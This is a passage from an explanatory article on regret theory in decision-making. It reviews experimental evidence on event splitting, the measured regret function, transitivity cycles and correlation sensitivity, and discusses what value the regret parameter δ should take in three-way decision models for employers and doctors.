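Each gamble has the same chance of winning in both arrangements, so expected utility theory predicts the same choice. Regret theory predicts that A is more attractive in the separate arrangement, because a lead of €12 counts for more than leads of €7 and €5 combined. Loomes and Sugden began testing predictions of this kind in 1987, and several early studies supported them.

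However, the overlapping arrangement also shows B's winning balls on two lines instead of one. Chris Starmer and Sugden found in 1993 that people give an event more weight when they see it as two parts. This would make B more attractive in the overlapping arrangement, as regret theory also predicts. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue wrote in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (2010) that this event-splitting effect could explain almost all the evidence for regret aversion up to that time.

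An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the separate arrangement but listing balls 31–60 and 61–90 on different lines. Regret theory predicts no change, while event splitting predicts that more people will choose B.

Guhling (2026) describes event-splitting effects as well documented, though there is little evidence on whether further splits make them stronger. In *Salience or event splitting*, Loewenfeld and Zheng re-examined recent experiments that seemed to support salience theory, a relative of regret theory in which large differences between outcomes attract attention. Most of the apparent salience effect came from event splitting, and no consistent effect remained once they controlled for it.

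Event splitting could also affect a three-way decision. If the employer's form lists "lacks the skills" and "would soon leave" separately instead of just "poor applicant", the employer may become more reluctant to hire, even though the payoffs and the total probability are the same. A researcher who saw only the higher acceptance threshold could wrongly attribute it to regret.

The early evidence for cycles is also disputed. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in 1991, and Starmer and Sugden in 1998, found cyclic choices about 20% of the time, and the cycles that regret theory predicts were more common than the reverse ones. But in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) cite a 2011 reanalysis by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who argued that the violations of transitivity in such studies were within statistical error.

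### Measuring the function from choices

Nobody can observe R directly, but choices between two gambles reveal Ψ, the function from the pairwise rule that combines utility, regret and rejoicing. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured it in 54 students in Barcelona, in sessions that lasted 55 minutes on average. Their method has two parts. The first finds amounts of money that are equally far apart in utility:

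1. Offer €20 with probability 1/3 and €16 otherwise, or a larger amount with probability 1/3 and €11 otherwise. Adjust the larger amount until the person is indifferent. The average answer was €34.60.
2. Replace the €20 with the person's own answer and repeat. The next average was €47.80.
3. Continue until there are five steps. The averages ran from €20 to €93.30.

Each of the five steps exactly makes up for getting €11 instead of €16 in the other event, so they all have the same value of Ψ. Since Ψ always increases, the steps are also equal in utility, whatever the shape of Ψ. Setting utility to 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top makes each step 0.2.

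The second part uses one step as the unit of measurement. The person chooses between two gambles. The first pays the fourth amount in the sequence with probability p and €20 otherwise. The second pays the third amount with probability p and a sum z otherwise. When z makes the person indifferent,

p Ψ(0.2) = (1 − p) Ψ(u(z)),

so Ψ(u(z)) is p/(1 − p) times Ψ(0.2). At p = 3/4, for example, z has to be far enough above €20 for the difference to count three times as much as one step. Without regret, that would be a utility difference of 0.6. The students' average was only 0.34, and a second measurement with other amounts gave 0.40. Large differences did count for disproportionately more.

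A power function fit the average data well, with exponents of 1.89 and 1.73 (an exponent of 1 means no regret). The median exponent for individuals was about 1.5. By one criterion, 37 students had a convex curve in the first measurement and four had a concave one. Event splitting can't explain this, because the experiment never split an event.

Probability weighting might also explain these answers. Under prospect theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. To tell the theories apart, Bleichrodt and colleagues added a question with p = 1/2. Regret theory predicts that z will then equal the first amount in the sequence. Prospect theory predicts this only for people who give a probability of 1/2 a weight of exactly 1/2, and most studies find a lower weight. The averages were close to regret theory's prediction, at €30.70 against a predicted €32.20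 in the first measurement and €25.90 against €26.70 in the second.

This check is weaker than it looks because the researchers excluded seven students whose answers to this question were too far from the regret prediction, and four more from the first measurement only, before comparing the averages. With everyone included, the difference in the first measurement was significant on one of two statistical tests.

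The individual results are also unreliable. The correlation between students' exponents in the two measurements was 0.02, so a student who appeared very regret-averse in the first was no more likely than anyone else to appear so in the second. The experiment supports using a typical curve for the group, but not estimating δ for a particular doctor or recruiter.

### What value should δ have?

Researchers assume a value for δ in the three-way models. Sun et al. and Qian et al. used 0.6 in their main examples, while Luo et al. used 0.3, as did Wang et al. in their 2023 method. The table compares these values with the measurements from Barcelona. The middle columns show the weight of a difference of 0.34 or 0.40 as a multiple of the weight of a difference of 0.2. The last column gives the employer's acceptance threshold under the pairwise rule.

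| Regret function | 0.34 against 0.2 | 0.40 against 0.2 | Employer's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret | 1.70 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, δ = 3 | 1.87 | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| Power, exponent 1.5 | 2.22 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| Measured average | 3 | 3 | |

On this scale, a δ of 0.3 or 0.6 is almost the same as no regret. To match the measured average, δ would have to be about 7.7 in the first measurement and 5.0 in the second. Even then, the exponential form fits only roughly. A difference of 0.11 should count a third as much as a difference of 0.2, but the formula makes it count 0.43 times as much with the first δ and 0.50 times with the second. The exponential Ψ is nearly straight for small differences, while the students' curve bends from the start.

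Using 5.0 or 7.7 in a three-way model instead would be a mistake. The function multiplies δ by a utility difference, so a value of δ has no meaning unless we know what utilities of 0 and 1 stand for. In Barcelona, the range from 0 to 1 covered about €73 in the first measurement and €41 in the second. If a student's regret depends on the number of euros missed, the first scale needs a δ about 1.8 times as large as the second. Much of the gap between 7.7 and 5.0 may therefore come from the scale rather than a change in the students.

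The distance from 0 to 1 covers serious harm to a patient in the doctor's table and the range of possible ratings for a design in the cabin example. A δ estimated from small gambles gives no information about regret on either scale.

A power function avoids the problem of scale, because doubling every difference multiplies all the values of Ψ by the same number, which cancels from the thresholds. With an exponent of 1.5, the employer's α is 0.89 whether payoffs run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. But α also stays at 0.89 when the stakes rise, whereas under exponential regret the thresholds move apart. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether the curve bends more at small or at large differences and found no clear pattern, so the data do not show which function is right.

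Anyone using δ in practice could repeat the two-part measurement with the outcomes of the actual decision and use the group average. Because individual values are so noisy, it would also be sensible to report the decisions at several values of δ, including zero.

### Cycles built for each person

If Ψ is convex, pairwise choices should sometimes form cycles, as they did for the cheese company. Earlier experimenters gave everyone the same gambles, so they might have missed the range in which a particular person's choices would cycle. To avoid this, Baillon and colleagues first measured each person's utility, then used the measurements to build that person's gambles.

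Their participants were 54 students in Rotterdam. The measured curve was again convex, with an exponent of 1.67 for the pooled data. The students then made the choices for 14 sets of three gambles. One set has three equally likely events and the following prizes, numbered by their place in the student's sequence.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
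| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two steps ahead of B in the first event and one step behind in each of the others. If two steps count for more than twice as much as one, the student prefers A. By the same reasoning, the student prefers B to C and C to A. Even slight convexity is enough to predict the cycle.

Cycles occurred in only 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the set, and averaged about 10%. If the students had chosen at random, the figure would have been 25%. The cycles that regret theory predicts were also slightly rarer than the reverse ones, at about 4% against 6%. Random mistakes are unlikely to have hidden the effect, because simulations of regret-averse people who make errors always produced cycles in more than 25% of cases, and in about 50% under the more realistic assumptions.

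Prospect theory, which doesn't allow cycles, predicted the same students' choices better, though not perfectly. This suggests that the convex curve in the first part came at least partly from probability weighting. Alternatively, as Baillon and colleagues mention, students may have used simpler rules in the test because it was harder, with three-outcome gambles instead of the two-outcome gambles in the measurement.

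The result also counts against comparison with the best action, because that rule predicts the same cycles when only two gambles are available. It is somewhat reassuring for users of pairwise models, since real decision makers may seldom face the cheese company's problem, but it also gives these users less reason to build that kind of regret into the model.

### Larger samples and a reversed effect

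Somasundaram and Diecidue repeated the Barcelona measurement with students in 2017 and again found mostly convex curves. A much larger study, *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* (Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng, 2023), did not find this. A third of its 1,004 online participants imagined having a rare disease and chose between treatments that gave them different numbers of months to live. The others chose between sums of money, which were real for some and hypothetical for the rest.

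The averages gave some support to regret theory, but the individual results did not. Of the 312 people with usable data, 181 had a convex curve and 131 a concave one, judged by the area under the curve. Judged by how the slope changed, 51 were convex, 84 were concave and the rest were unclear. Andersson and colleagues also asked a question for which regret theory predicts a definite answer. Only 44% of the 312 both gave that answer and had a convex curve by the area measure. With a lenient version of the slope measure, the share was 21.5%.

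Most participants never reached this stage. Many failed the comprehension questions or made choices that no one would make on purpose, and others gave answers that no increasing regret function could fit. Online participants may be noisier than students in a laboratory. But the participants who remained were the more careful ones, and the choices of more than half of them did not fit the theory. Regret was no stronger for health than for money, which fits poorly with the idea that medical decisions most need to account for regret.

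Participants in this study did not learn what the other option would have paid, and people may anticipate regret only when they expect to find out. The lack of feedback could explain the weak results, but the evidence is mixed. Andersson and colleagues report that immediate feedback changed attitudes in Somasundaram and Diecidue's experiment, but not in the way their theory predicted. They also report that it had no significant effect in a later experiment by Loewenfeld and Zheng.

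That later experiment, reported in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025), is the most direct test because it doesn't depend on measuring anyone's utility. People choose between gambles that have the same payoffs with the same probabilities and differ only in which event brings each payoff. Suppose three events are equally likely. Gamble X pays €20, €10 and nothing, and gamble Y pays €10, nothing and €20. Expected utility and prospect theory predict indifference. Regret theory predicts a preference for Y, which is €20 ahead in one event and €10 behind in each of the other two.

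Overall, the choices went the other way, towards gambles like X. A minority of participants produced this pattern, and most were not sensitive to how the payoffs lined up. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) reports that when participants were grouped by their choices, no group matched regret theory.

The minority may give large differences less than proportional weight, or they may prefer whichever gamble is more likely to come out ahead. In October 2024 the same researchers ran a further experiment, registered as *Correlation sensitivity*, to investigate the mechanism. Whenever the applicant is good, hiring beats another interview and an interview beats rejection. An employer who preferred the option more likely to come out ahead would therefore hire above p = 0.5, reject below it and never hold another interview.

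### Experiments without a deferment option

Participants in these experiments had to choose one of two gambles. They could not accept, defer or reject a case, so the experiments do not test the three-way thresholds. Bleichrodt and colleagues did not let participants say they were indifferent, because that would have been an easy way to avoid thinking about the question. Deferring can also be attractive as a way to avoid thinking, which is unrelated to regret.

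People may also defer because they can't rank the options. Baggott (2025) describes a theory by the economist Rahmani in which a person makes several comparisons of the kind regret theory uses, chooses if they all agree, and remains undecided if they conflict. In a three-way decision, such a person might defer a case even if the extra information weren't worth obtaining. The theory has no experimental support so far. It treats deferral as a sign of conflict, while the three-way models treat it as an action with a payoff.

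Experimenters could give people the employer's table, vary p and record where they switch. With a regret exponent of 1.5, the pairwise rule predicts switches at about 0.11 and 0.89. Prospect theory predicts almost the same, about 0.10 and 0.90, with linear utility and the average probability weighting that Baillon and colleagues measured, so a wide deferment range would not be evidence for regret in particular. Removing the option to hire would be more informative, because it changes the rejection threshold if people compare outcomes with the best action, but not if they follow prospect theory.

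### Predicting decisions and giving advice

A hospital that wants to predict how many patients its doctors will send for tests needs a model that matches their behaviour, and the evidence gives it little reason to choose regret theory over prospect theory. If the hospital has records of past decisions, it could estimate the doctors' thresholds directly, without either theory.

An accurate model of how people choose may be a poor guide to how they should choose, because it may include their mistakes. Bell's argument for including regret is that it is a real harm to the person who feels it. A patient who would be tormented by having refused a treatment can reasonably take that into account, even if experiments find that people feel little regret on average.

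These findings weaken the case for applying one regret function to everyone. Many people show no regret aversion, and a standard δ would give them thresholds that match neither their feelings nor their expected losses. An adviser has a reason to respect a convex curve that comes from regret, but should correct one that comes from giving a probability of 0.9 too little weight. The choices in the Barcelona experiment are consistent with both explanations.

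It also matters whose regret the model counts. An employer who decides for their own firm bears most of the consequences, but when a doctor orders an unnecessary test to avoid regret, part of the burden falls on the patient, who may prefer to go home. There is a much stronger case for including the patient's regret in the table than the doctor's.

An adviser can avoid choosing δ by describing the trade-off to the employer. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the employer moves the thresholds from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.11 and 0.89. The employer then holds about 178 more interviews and makes about 28 fewer mistakes. At the payoffs in the original table, the extra interviews lower the total payoff by about 36 and the avoided mistakes raise it by about 28. The employer can then decide whether peace of mind is worth the net loss of about 8.
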